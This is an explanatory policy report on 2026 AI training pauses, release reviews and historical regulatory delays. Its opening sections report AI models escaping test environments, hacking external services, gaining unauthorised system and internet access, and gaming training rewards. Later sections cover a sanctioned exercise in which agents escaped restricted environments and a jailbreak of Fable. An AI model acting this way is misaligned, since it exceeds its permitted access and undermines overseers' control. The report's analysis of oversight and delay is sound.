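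## The company pauses of 2026 and what they delayed

Waiting periods and quotas are mostly still proposals, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their own work. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during testing.

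Both companies then paused some reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and error. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explain what the companies stopped that summer. In the autumn, a second OpenAI pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* mentions a halted release. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports why Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

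| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Two weeks | Securing research systems after the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller runs to test safeguards | Until 28 August | Gathering more evidence that its models behave as intended |
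| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL tasks for unreleased models, and some cybersecurity tests | Lower-risk RL training | Several weeks for most of it | Claude's access to real systems during tests |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Security testing | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of earlier models | Open-ended | Unauthorised behaviour by the model |
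| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Other research and development | At least six weeks | Meeting a higher safety standard, with no incident behind it |

### What the stops held up

None of these pauses stopped all work, so the length of each is closer to an upper limit on the delay than an estimate of it. RL uses so much of American developers' compute that two weeks with little RL is a real loss. But OpenAI's other research continued, and some of the idle chips could presumably be used for other work.

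It is harder to tell how long OpenAI's hold on its largest run lasted. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, and 80,000 Hours (2026) puts the pause at "a few weeks", but the company's statements give no start date. It is also unclear how far the run had got before the hold, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August but said in September that it had been "restarted". The larger runs on hold were for future versions of Astra. OpenAI also delayed parts of the development and release of Astra itself, but did not say by how much.

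Anthropic paused only some of the tasks its models train on, and most of those were back in use by 31 August. Some high-risk ones still had to wait for a manual review or a better monitor. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* suggests that this pause was plausibly much more expensive than the pause in cybersecurity tests. It also states, with fair confidence, that Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had just released, finished training well before the pause. If so, the pause could only have delayed later models, and Fable 5.1's release date is not evidence of its effect.

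The same Anthropic statement describes two earlier interruptions that drew less attention. In February the company discarded three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier copy. Those three lost days are about the cleanest measurement available, though their effect on any later milestone is a separate question.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to its RL tasks for roughly a month. It had been producing new tasks faster than it could check them, and during the freeze it flagged over 10% of them as broken, easy to cheat on or otherwise faulty. Product teams also paused most new features that spring while about 150 engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. A month of repairs like this might delay progress by less than a month, and could even save as much time as it takes, because a model learns little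 of use from a broken task.

OpenAI's September pause was shorter than the summer one but probably delayed research more per day, because it also stopped the company from using its frontier models internally. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI says its AI agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If researchers could still have used older models, they would have lost only the extra speed of the newest ones, as in a waiting period. Without any models, the company would have lost most of its combined human and AI research labour for 11 days.

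During part of the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments, and they succeeded by finding previously unknown software flaws. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, later said that the pause had really hurt its competitive position, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). They also complained that they had to decide without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. They did not say how much the pause had hurt OpenAI, and a company that wants credit for its caution has some reason to describe the harm as large. The public did not learn that the pause had ended until 23 October, three weeks after training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

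The halted rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra is a different kind of delay, because it kept an existing model from customers but did not undo any training. The delays in the table also can't simply be added up, because their effects on customers may overlap. If the runs that OpenAI held back in August were meant for this model, the weeks lost then stopped mattering to customers once the release was on hold for another reason.

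Some of the new safeguards outlast the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors. Because this percentage is fixed, like a compute quota, the delay can't exceed the time compute takes to grow by the same percentage. With compute growing fivefold a year, the delay is at most about six weeks if the 20% applies to all of OpenAI's R&D compute, and about two weeks if it applies to a third. By this rough calculation, the monitoring could delay OpenAI about as much as the pauses did.

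In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who argued that pacing means companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delay for a fixed period. The summer pauses mostly worked like that. OpenAI went through its workloads one by one and restarted each when it met the new requirements, so the length of the pause depended on how long the repairs took.

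### Six weeks that may cost three days

Anthropic's postponed pretraining run is the only one of these pauses with a published estimate of its effect on the frontier. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the project thinks is a slight underestimate.

The flow method of counting effective compute gives a similar result, with a six-week pause shrinking to a delay of less than three days a year after it began. Suppose a developer's effective compute grows at the recent rate of 17.5-fold a year, and the developer then trains nothing for six weeks while its stock of chips and its methods keep improving as before. At the end of the pause, it lacks training worth about 0.39 times the effective compute it had at the start. That missing amount stays the same size while the developer's effective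 compute grows. A year after the pause began, the developer would otherwise have had 17.5 times its starting amount, so it is only about 2% short, which it makes up in less than three days.

| When the milestone would have arrived, counted from the start of the pause | Delay from six weeks without training |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 22 days |
| 6 months | 11 days |
| 12 months | 3 days |
| 18 months | less than a day |

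The AI Futures Model has many more parts than this calculation, and the match at 12 months depends on the growth rate. The delay at 12 months is about five days with tenfold growth a year and about one day with 50-fold growth. The delay would be longer if the calculation included the help that a better model would have given to research during those weeks, and shorter if it accounted for the training that Anthropic continued.

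The bigger uncertainty is whether progress from training accumulates that smoothly. A pretraining run usually starts a new model from scratch, so if Anthropic's next model starts six weeks late, it will probably arrive several weeks late too. The delay is a few days only if the company can make up the difference, for example by training with better methods and more chips than it would have had in November. If some dangerous capability appears only in a model of the new size, and Anthropic would have been the first to build one, the delay to that capability could be much closer to six weeks.

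The estimate also assumes that research continues, but Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety and security projects. Mathur reports that dozens, mostly from RL, pretraining and inference, had already moved, and that more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, are now following. If these people would otherwise have improved capabilities, their move delays progress too. Amodei may also postpone the run beyond January if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* (2026).

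Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to twelve months. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American competitor, six weeks would be half of its lead. It would be an eighth to a quarter of the American lead over Chinese models.

This doesn't contradict the estimate of 2 to 3 days, because Amodei is talking about one company's position and Lifland about the date when a capability arrives. In the table above, the developer is weeks behind schedule for the first few months and has nearly caught up after a year. Customers choose between the models currently on sale, so a temporary shortfall can do lasting commercial damage. According to 80,000 Hours, every week that a company holds back gives rivals a week to release a better model and win over customers,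 investors and researchers. A pause can therefore seriously harm a company while barely changing when anyone reaches a dangerous capability.

### Too short to show up in the scores

Capability scores can't settle how much time the pauses cost. At the older trend of about 15 ECI points a year, a month of progress is worth 1.25 points. If all progress had stopped for the length of each pause, the frontier would have lost the following:

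| Length of a complete stop | Loss at 15 points a year | Loss at 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 11 days | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 2 weeks | 0.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 6 weeks | 1.7 points | 3.3 points |

Epoch AI re-estimates the index as new results come in, which can move old scores by up to about a point. One point equals 24 days of progress on the older trend and nearly two weeks on the faster one. Even assuming nothing else continued, the 11-day and two-week stops would have delayed progress by about that much or less, and Lifland's 2 to 3 days are far less.

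Scores are also available only when a company releases a model or lets someone test it. Release dates move by weeks for many ordinary reasons, such as a failed run or a competitor's launch, and a late release doesn't by itself show what caused the delay.

The trend against which a delay would be measured is also uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic works out to 1.9 to 3.5 points a month. That 1.6-point range is larger than the loss from a complete two-week stop at the faster rate.

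Anthropic's progress sped up in the same months that it discarded three days of training, froze its RL tasks and paused the riskiest of them. This suggests that interruptions of that size don't reverse a strong trend, though they may still have caused some delay.

Company records would be better evidence than benchmarks. They would show when a run was due to start, when it did start and what the chips did in between, and a reviewer with access like METR's could compare the two dates. According to Infobae, OpenAI has also decided to publish how its models' perplexity has changed over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so these figures might reveal a late pretraining run. They would probably reveal little about a pause in RL, which trains a model to complete tasks rather than to predict text, and OpenAI paused RL in both the summer and September.

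## Measured regulatory delay in other industries

The company pauses of 2026 were too short for outsiders to measure their effects. In other fields, governments have held back products or research for years, long enough for researchers to estimate the effects.

### New drugs after 1962

Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found the safety evidence inadequate within 180 days. That year Congress also required proof that a drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over clinical tests. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

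The law may not have caused all of that fall, because the number had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, therefore forecast what would have happened without the law. He assumed that the number of drugs companies want on the market depends on how much people spend on doctors and how many prescriptions they fill, and that each year companies close part of the gap between that number and the drugs they already have. The model was fitted to data from 1948 to 1962 and explained 80% of the variation, including the drop before the law. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the law.

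The forecast rests on only 15 yearly observations, and the model does not measure how hard new drugs had become to find. If the easy discoveries were running out, the forecast was too high. Peltzman checked it against Britain. In 1960 and 1961, American companies introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one, but from 1966 to 1971 the ratio was 0.52. American output had therefore fallen to 46% of what it would have been if it had kept pace with Britain's, compared with 34% in his model for the same years. In the terms used for compute cuts, the slowdown factor was about 2.2 by the British comparison and 2.9 by the model.

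Peltzman thought the British comparison understated the American law's effect. Most new British drugs came from companies that also sold in the United States, so the law probably discouraged some new drugs in Britain too. Thalidomide, the drug whose effects on European babies prompted Congress to act, may have made companies more cautious in both countries, but comparing the two cancels out any caution they shared.

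Companies introduced about 129 new drugs in the eight years to 1970. At the predicted rate, that would have taken a little over three years, so by this count American drug development was nearly five years behind. But the count treats all drugs as equal, and Congress wanted to keep out drugs that didn't work. Peltzman reasoned that if the drugs that disappeared had been mostly useless, the remaining ones should have sold better, and he found no strong evidence that they did. New drugs' share of prescriptions a year after launch fell from 1.58% to 0.57%, about as steeply as their number. If diuretics and oral contraceptives, two large new categories, are included, the share fell only from 1.77% to 1.18%. Peltzman estimated that the net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drugs, not counting any gain in safety.

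### Late drugs and missing drugs

Other researchers compared the dates on which the same drug reached different countries. Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, found that from 1962 to 1971 nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. *The drug lag* (1989) repeated the comparison for 1977 to 1987:

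| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs introduced there first | 114 | 41 |
| Average lead over the other country | 60.7 months | 28.9 months |
| Drugs available only there | 70 | 54 |

The 155 drugs in the first row reached Britain about three years earlier on average. The gap in missing drugs had become much smaller than in Wardell's decade, but drugs still tended to arrive late. Some of the drugs Wardell counted as missing probably arrived after his study ended.

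An average lead leaves out drugs that have reached only one country, because these cases, which statisticians call censored, have no second date. This makes the lag look shorter than it is, since the drugs with the longest delays are the most likely to be left out. Survival analysis avoids this by estimating the chance, in each year, that a drug not yet in the second country will arrive there.

Every country in these comparisons regulated drugs, so the lag measures only how much slower one system was than another. *The drug lag issue* (1992), a literature review, reports that most studies found long delays in Sweden and Norway as well as the United States, and the shortest delays in Britain and West Germany.

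The same law could also cause very different delays depending on who applied it. According to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, the FDA approved no new blood-pressure drugs from 1963 to 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. New managers in the responsible division later cleared the backlog, and the range of these drugs available to American patients moved closer to that in other countries. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers, and reviews became faster.

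*Peltzman Revisited* covers two more recent cases of easier approval. After Congress renewed the fees for generic drugs in 2017 and regulatory barriers fell, significantly more manufacturers entered the market. In 2020, faster vaccine approval had very large net benefits. An estimate of delay based only on a rule's text therefore leaves out the number of reviewers and their priorities.

### Stem cells and federal money

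In 1998, scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. In August 2001, President Bush limited federal funding for research on them to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money to study new lines, but they had to keep that work separate from their federally funded research.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect. They took 16 important stem cell papers from before the policy and counted how many later papers cited them each year, separately for American and foreign authors. For comparison, they did the same for RNA interference (RNAi), a way of silencing genes. RNAi research had also begun with an American breakthrough in 1998, and the policy did not affect it. Before 2001, Americans wrote a similar share of the citing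 papers in both fields.

The estimate compares the American position in the two fields after the policy. Suppose Americans wrote 90 RNAi papers for every 100 by foreign authors, but only 45 stem cell papers for every 100. The policy would then appear to have halved American stem cell output. Anything that affected American science as a whole, such as the attacks of September 2001 or the growth of research in Asia, should show up in both fields and cancel out. Furman and his colleagues found:

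| Period | American output relative to the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 49% |
| 2002–2003 | 41% |
| 2004–2007 | 71% |

By 2007 the shortfall was no longer statistically significant. If every year counts equally, American scientists lost nearly three years' worth of papers over the seven years. Stem cell research as a whole was probably delayed by much less, because laboratories abroad continued their work.

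The measured effect depends heavily on the comparison field. When the researchers compared embryonic stem cell research with other stem cell research, most of the effect disappeared, leaving a drop only in 2002 and 2003. They considered this a poor comparison because many laboratories worked with both kinds of cell and could switch between them, so the policy indirectly affected the other research too.

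Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*. They counted 1,847 papers on these cells up to 2010 and found no significant effect on the American total. Americans took part in 34% of the work, the same as in RNAi. But only 42 of those papers appeared in the first five years, so the American share for the whole period would hardly have changed even if American scientists had published nothing in that time. Both results can be true if the policy slowed American research early on and the researchers later recovered.

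Better-connected scientists recovered first. Output fell by about a third on average at the 25 leading American universities and by 46% at other institutions. The leading universities recovered almost completely after 2003. They could raise private money. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards. State governments also provided $250 million in 2007, according to Vakili and colleagues, but the first state grants came at the end of 2005, after the recovery had begun.

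Countries that restricted the research itself, such as Germany and Japan, did much worse than the United States. In Vakili and colleagues' data, the restrictive countries had 11% of embryonic stem cell publications, but 28% of other stem cell publications and 25% of RNAi publications. The American policy limited only one source of funding, so scientists could find others.

Some of the American shortfall came before the policy could have caused it. Output had already halved in 2001, but Bush announced the policy only in August, and a project usually takes six months to a year to produce a paper. The new administration had held up all grant proposals in the field from the start of that year while it reviewed the options. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that this uncertainty, rather than the policy, may have put researchers off.

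### A virus research pause with no end date

In January 2012, 39 researchers agreed to a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They did not end it until a year later, according to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The pause would last until the government had adopted a new policy, according to the health department, HHS. Agencies could make exceptions for research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. An observer quoted by KCUR (2014), a Kansas City radio station, welcomed the process as "not open-ended". It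 took more than three years:

| Step | Date | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Pause begins | October 2014 | 0 |
| First public symposium | December 2014 | 2 |
| Contractor delivers its analysis of risks and benefits | April 2016 | 18 |
| Advisory board delivers its recommendations | May 2016 | 19 |
| White House issues guidance to agencies | January 2017 | 27 |
| HHS adopts a framework, and its research agency ends the pause | December 2017 | 38 |

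Half of the 38 months came after the expert advice was complete, while officials turned it into a policy.

The pause affected 18 laboratories, according to ASBMB, a society of American biochemists. It probably also delayed work that it didn't cover. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a leading flu researcher, told KCUR that he had to pause experiments the government had already approved and needed guidance on whether the rule applied to several other projects.

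Nobody seems to have measured how much the pause delayed the science. *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023) found about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 on making pathogens stronger or weaker, or roughly 300 a year. Half had authors at American institutions. A drop at 18 laboratories would hardly show in that total. The papers are also hard to sort, because researchers often can't predict whether an experiment will make a pathogen more dangerous.

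Interruptions can also drive people out of research. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) used tax records to follow staff of university laboratories that depended on a single grant. When funding lapsed for more than 30 days, the chance that a staff member had no job in the United States rose by 3 percentage points, or 40%. The change appeared permanent for about half of the people affected. These lapses were delays in renewing ordinary grants, but a regulatory pause that stops grants could have a similar effect.

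### Why nuclear construction is hard to untangle

American nuclear plants took much longer to build in the 1970s and 1980s than before, and experts still dispute how much of the increase was due to regulation. Safety rules changed repeatedly, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and utilities had to alter half-built plants. But interest rates also rose, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had forecast, which gave them other reasons to delay.

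The stem cell method doesn't work well here because the rules changed many times rather than on one date, and no group of similar American plants was exempt. Researchers can compare countries, but countries also differ in who builds the plants and whether they repeat the same design. AI regulation would be equally hard to evaluate if a government kept revising its requirements while companies were training models.

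### Applying the evidence to AI

The biggest difference between the drug law and the stem cell policy was how easily people could get around them. A company that wanted to sell to American patients had to satisfy the FDA, wherever it developed the drug and whoever paid for it, and drugs were still arriving late 15 to 25 years after the law. American stem cell scientists could find other money and foreign partners, and they recovered in about six years. Chip export controls look more like the stem cell policy, because Chinese developers can rent restricted chips abroad. A waiting period that covered every frontier developer would be closer to the drug law.

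AI models also cross borders more easily than drugs, which need approval in each country. A model trained in one country can serve customers in another, and anyone can download an open-weight model. The drug lag measures how late a drug reaches one country's patients, so it is a better guide to delayed AI launches in Europe than to when a capability first exists anywhere. A better guide to that would be how much the American drug law reduced the number of new drugs worldwide. Peltzman suspected that the law also reduced British output, but he did not measure by how much.

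When a single company pauses, comparing it with the companies that keep going can misstate the delay, because the pause can affect them too. If they speed up by winning customers or staff from the paused company, the comparison overstates the delay. If they also slow down, for instance because they usually learn from the paused company's releases, it understates the delay, as the British drug figures probably did.

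There are also few AI developers to compare. Drug companies introduced dozens of new drugs a year before 1962, and Peltzman's model typically missed the yearly number by about five, so a shortfall of 25 was clearly larger than its usual error. Suppose AI companies released six frontier models a year at random times. Chance would typically move the yearly count by two or three, and a rule that halved the rate would have to run for nearly three years before the drop reached two standard deviations, enough to distinguish it clearly from chance. By then, the trend used to estimate how many models would have been released without the rule could be badly out of date.

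The drug slowdown factor of 2.2 to 2.9 would be misleading if applied to AI, because drugs and models develop on different timescales and affect later research differently. Before 1962, a drug took about two years to go from clinical trials to approval, so a 60-day wait would have added about 8%. If an AI company finishes a new model every four months, a 60-day wait is half that interval. The company loses much less than half its progress, because research continues, but it also loses some of the help it would have had from each model in building the next. A new drug doesn't usually help chemists invent the next one, and none of the four cases has a comparable feedback loop.

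The virus pauses are more useful as a warning that a pause can outlast its planned end date. Gould and Bostock's estimate of a 126-day delay assumes that every 60-day wait ends on time, but Amodei's proposal would let an agency extend the wait. If every wait lasted six times as long as planned, as the researchers' 60-day pause did, the delay would be much longer than 126 days, but less than six times as long (about two years), because longer waits add less delay per day of waiting. AI companies would probably push harder than virologists to end a pause, since they lose customers while they wait. OpenAI's own pauses lasted only weeks.

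## Delaying training compared with delaying release and use

A rule that delays sales of a new AI model may not slow development, because the company can use the model in its own research months before any customer sees it. A drug company, by contrast, gains little from a new drug until patients can take it.

### Four dates for one capability

Four dates matter for any capability: when a company finishes training a model that has it, when the company's staff start using the model, when outsiders get access, and when use is wide enough to change how people work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment, which begins at the second date, as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it.

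A model's training and its public release can be months apart. Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. Around early April it said that it would not release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*. In June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable, a version of the later Mythos 5 with added safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too great a cyber risk to release without those safeguards.

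| Date | Risk that can begin then | Measures that move the date directly |
|---|---|---|
| Training finished | Theft of the model's weights | Chip limits, compute quotas, training pauses |
| Internal use | Loss of control, faster self-improvement | Waiting periods, age limits on research models |
| Release | Misuse by customers | Release reviews, national blocks |
| Wide adoption | Job disruption | Rules on how hospitals, banks or schools use AI |

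Some risks can start earlier than the table suggests. The OpenAI model that gained limited internet access in September was still a research model. Misuse can also begin before release if someone steals the weights, and the AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a determined state.

Internal use is risky partly because companies restrict their own staff less than their customers. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can read a company's private code or launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies may also test internal systems less thoroughly and find problems only after something fails. It calls this speculative because outsiders see little of what happens inside companies.

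### What the American release review delays

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) set up a release review in June. Developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. A model that was excellent at AI research but poor at hacking would not be reviewed, although the two skills tend to go together because both consist largely of coding.

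The 30-day period ends when partners get the model, and the order sets no minimum interval between partner access and public release. Several summaries, including *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, wrongly describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. An abandoned draft from May allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

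The difference between these review lengths may matter less than it seems. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the measured American lead because leading companies hold their best models back before release. If a company would have held a model for two months anyway, and the government tests it during that time, a review of 14 or 30 days causes no delay, and a 90-day review delays release by about one month.

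It is also hard to tell how the review works in practice. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported in late July that the exact process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was really voluntary were all still unclear. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the rules were still secret in September, although the big companies had read them. Open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

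Fable's case suggests that "voluntary" may mean little in practice. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, but soon after Fable's release the government restricted it over a jailbreak, a way of getting round its safeguards. On the seventh day of the suspension, thezvi wrote in *AI #173* that Anthropic could not possibly fix the problem, because a model that is good at writing secure code is also good at finding security holes in code. He thought the suspension was slightly less likely than not to end by 1 July. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes the result as a "de facto" preapproval regime.

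### A six-month hold, step by step

Suppose a company normally starts using a model in research as soon as training ends in month 0, and releases it two months later. Other firms then take a year to adopt it widely. The table compares two possible rules. A release hold requires the company to wait six months longer than usual before each release. An internal-use wait bars it from using a model in research for six months after training, but lets it release the model as usual.

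| Event | No rule | Release hold | Internal-use wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training finished | Month 0 | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| First use in research | Month 0 | Month 0 | Month 6 |
| Public release | Month 2 | Month 8 | Month 2 |
| Wide adoption | Month 14 | Month 20 | Month 14 |

Under the release hold, the company still uses each new model to help build the next one on the usual schedule, so it reaches Automated Coder or SAR on the same date as it would without the hold. The hold changes only what the public can see. If the company finishes a model every four months, it always has two models that the public has not seen, whereas without the hold it has one such model half of the time.

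The hold also widens the capability gap between the best internal model and the best public one. At 15 ECI points a year, it raises the gap from 2.5 points to 10. At 29 points a year, it raises the gap from about 5 points to about 19, even though the public would be eight months behind in both cases.

Under the internal-use wait, customers get the model four months before the company's researchers may use it. The wait also delays subsequent models, by up to about four months if AI's contribution to research speed doubles before the milestone.

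A release hold could even bring internal milestones forward slightly, because the company could do research on some of the chips it would otherwise need to serve a popular new model. If the share of compute going to research rose from 60% to 70%, and total compute grew fivefold a year, the company would gain at most about five weeks. But it might also earn less during the hold, in which case it could buy fewer chips later. Amodei has complained of "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but he seems not to have said how costly.

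### Few laws reach internal use

Kwon and Casper examined four legal frameworks as they stood in January 2026. The California and New York laws explicitly cover internal use, but mostly by requiring reports. Companies must send regulators quarterly summaries and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law defines "extensively", a key word for deciding when they cover internal use.

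The EU's AI Act seems to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. Companies must submit detailed reports on a model only once they place it on the market. The fourth framework, a proposed American federal law, would let regulators enforce its rules only when a company releases a system.

The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill, would also require confidential reports on the risks of internal use, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues. The reports could show a regulator when a delay is needed, but they wouldn't delay anything themselves.

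Amodei's proposed law would go further. Mathur reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and that regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release. Anthropic has voluntarily delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times.

### Time for defenders, and what it costs

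The main argument for a release hold is that it gives defenders a head start. Hospitals, banks and software makers could use a new model to find and repair flaws in their systems before criminals have access to it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already release some models to selected partners first. The June order also set up a clearinghouse to check the flaws that AI finds and distribute the repairs.

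Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Amodei said that scale was typical of what AI was finding across the industry. A small hospital with few engineers would presumably need far longer than 30 days to fix even a fraction as many.

A hold also leaves rivals with fewer fresh models to copy, which could limit how much it helps Chinese developers to catch up.

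Holding back a release hurts customers first. Hayes and colleagues warn that a review could delay access to new capabilities for businesses that rely on frontier models but don't build them. A review could also delay any medical or scientific benefit that depends on outsiders using the model. Fist and colleagues would accept only measures that slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. If pacing becomes necessary, they want companies to move resources from the riskiest research towards making AI safer and spreading what already exists. A release hold does nearly the opposite, because it lets research continue while customers wait.

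Companies and governments also learn less during a hold. When a model is on sale, customers complain, researchers test it and journalists write about its failures. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of this feedback. The government acted on Fable's jailbreak only after release, so a longer private test might have missed it, although a more demanding review might have caught it. Releasing a model to selected partners provides some of this feedback, but partners chosen for their reliability are unlikely to misuse a model as inventively as the public.

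A hold probably delays job disruption by less than its own length. If firms adopt AI slowly because they have to reorganise their work, they can start reorganising with the models they already have, and the held model may still reach them before they are ready for it. The 20 months in the table are therefore probably too long.

### A blocked chatbot and late launches

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, where people were already using it, until 28 April.

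Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-sharing platform. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Data on Google searches and on Tor, a network that hides a user's location, showed that Italians quickly began using tools to get round the block.

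The size of that drop is doubtful. When the same researchers later followed more than 36,000 GitHub users, they found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The evidence of circumvention is more useful here. The block officially lasted four weeks, but anyone willing to disguise their location could get around it within days. Disguising a location would not get around a hold that applies everywhere, because there would be no public version to reach.

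Companies have also launched AI products late in the EU:

| Product | First public launch | EU launch | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | under 3 months |

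The delays had different causes. Ireland's privacy regulator had questions about Bard, while Apple blamed EU competition law. Some of the lag may reflect the companies' own priorities. These cases also don't show the average delay, because they leave out the many products that reached the EU on the same day as everywhere else.

### How soon open models follow

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, and users can remove the safeguards. Holding back a release can therefore prevent misuse only until a comparable open-weight model arrives. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about a year. In late 2025, it estimated a lag of about three months on average. Most comparisons from 2026 put the lag at four to seven months.

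In the six-month hold example, a comparable open model would arrive between month 6 and month 9 if it came four to seven months after the normal release in month 2. The held model goes on sale in month 8, so the open model could come first, probably with weaker safeguards. The open model would arrive later if its developers depend on copying the closed one.

Defenders have time to prepare from the day they get the model until the day attackers get a similar one. In the example, giving partners access when training ends, instead of at the normal release, adds two months, even if the public release date doesn't change.

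Mythos is a real-world test of this. ChinaTalk reports that in June 2026 Jie Tang, a co-founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), predicted that China would have a model on par with Mythos before the end of the year. That would be within nine months of Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos. Tang has an obvious interest in the forecast, and a Chinese model that matches Mythos on general benchmarks might still be worse at hacking.

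## Why part of a delay is lost again

A rule that limits one input to AI development leaves the others free to grow. Algorithms improve, chips accumulate, and developers move to work that the rule doesn't cover. An initial delay of a year may therefore shrink to a few months by the time a dangerous capability arrives. Two measures together can also gain less time than the sum of their separate delays.

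### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Suppose governments ban every training run above a fixed number of operations, and a dangerous capability needs ten times that number today. If software efficiency grows *a*-fold a year, the capability fits under the cap after

ln 10 / ln *a* years

If it needs 100 times the cap today, the time doubles.

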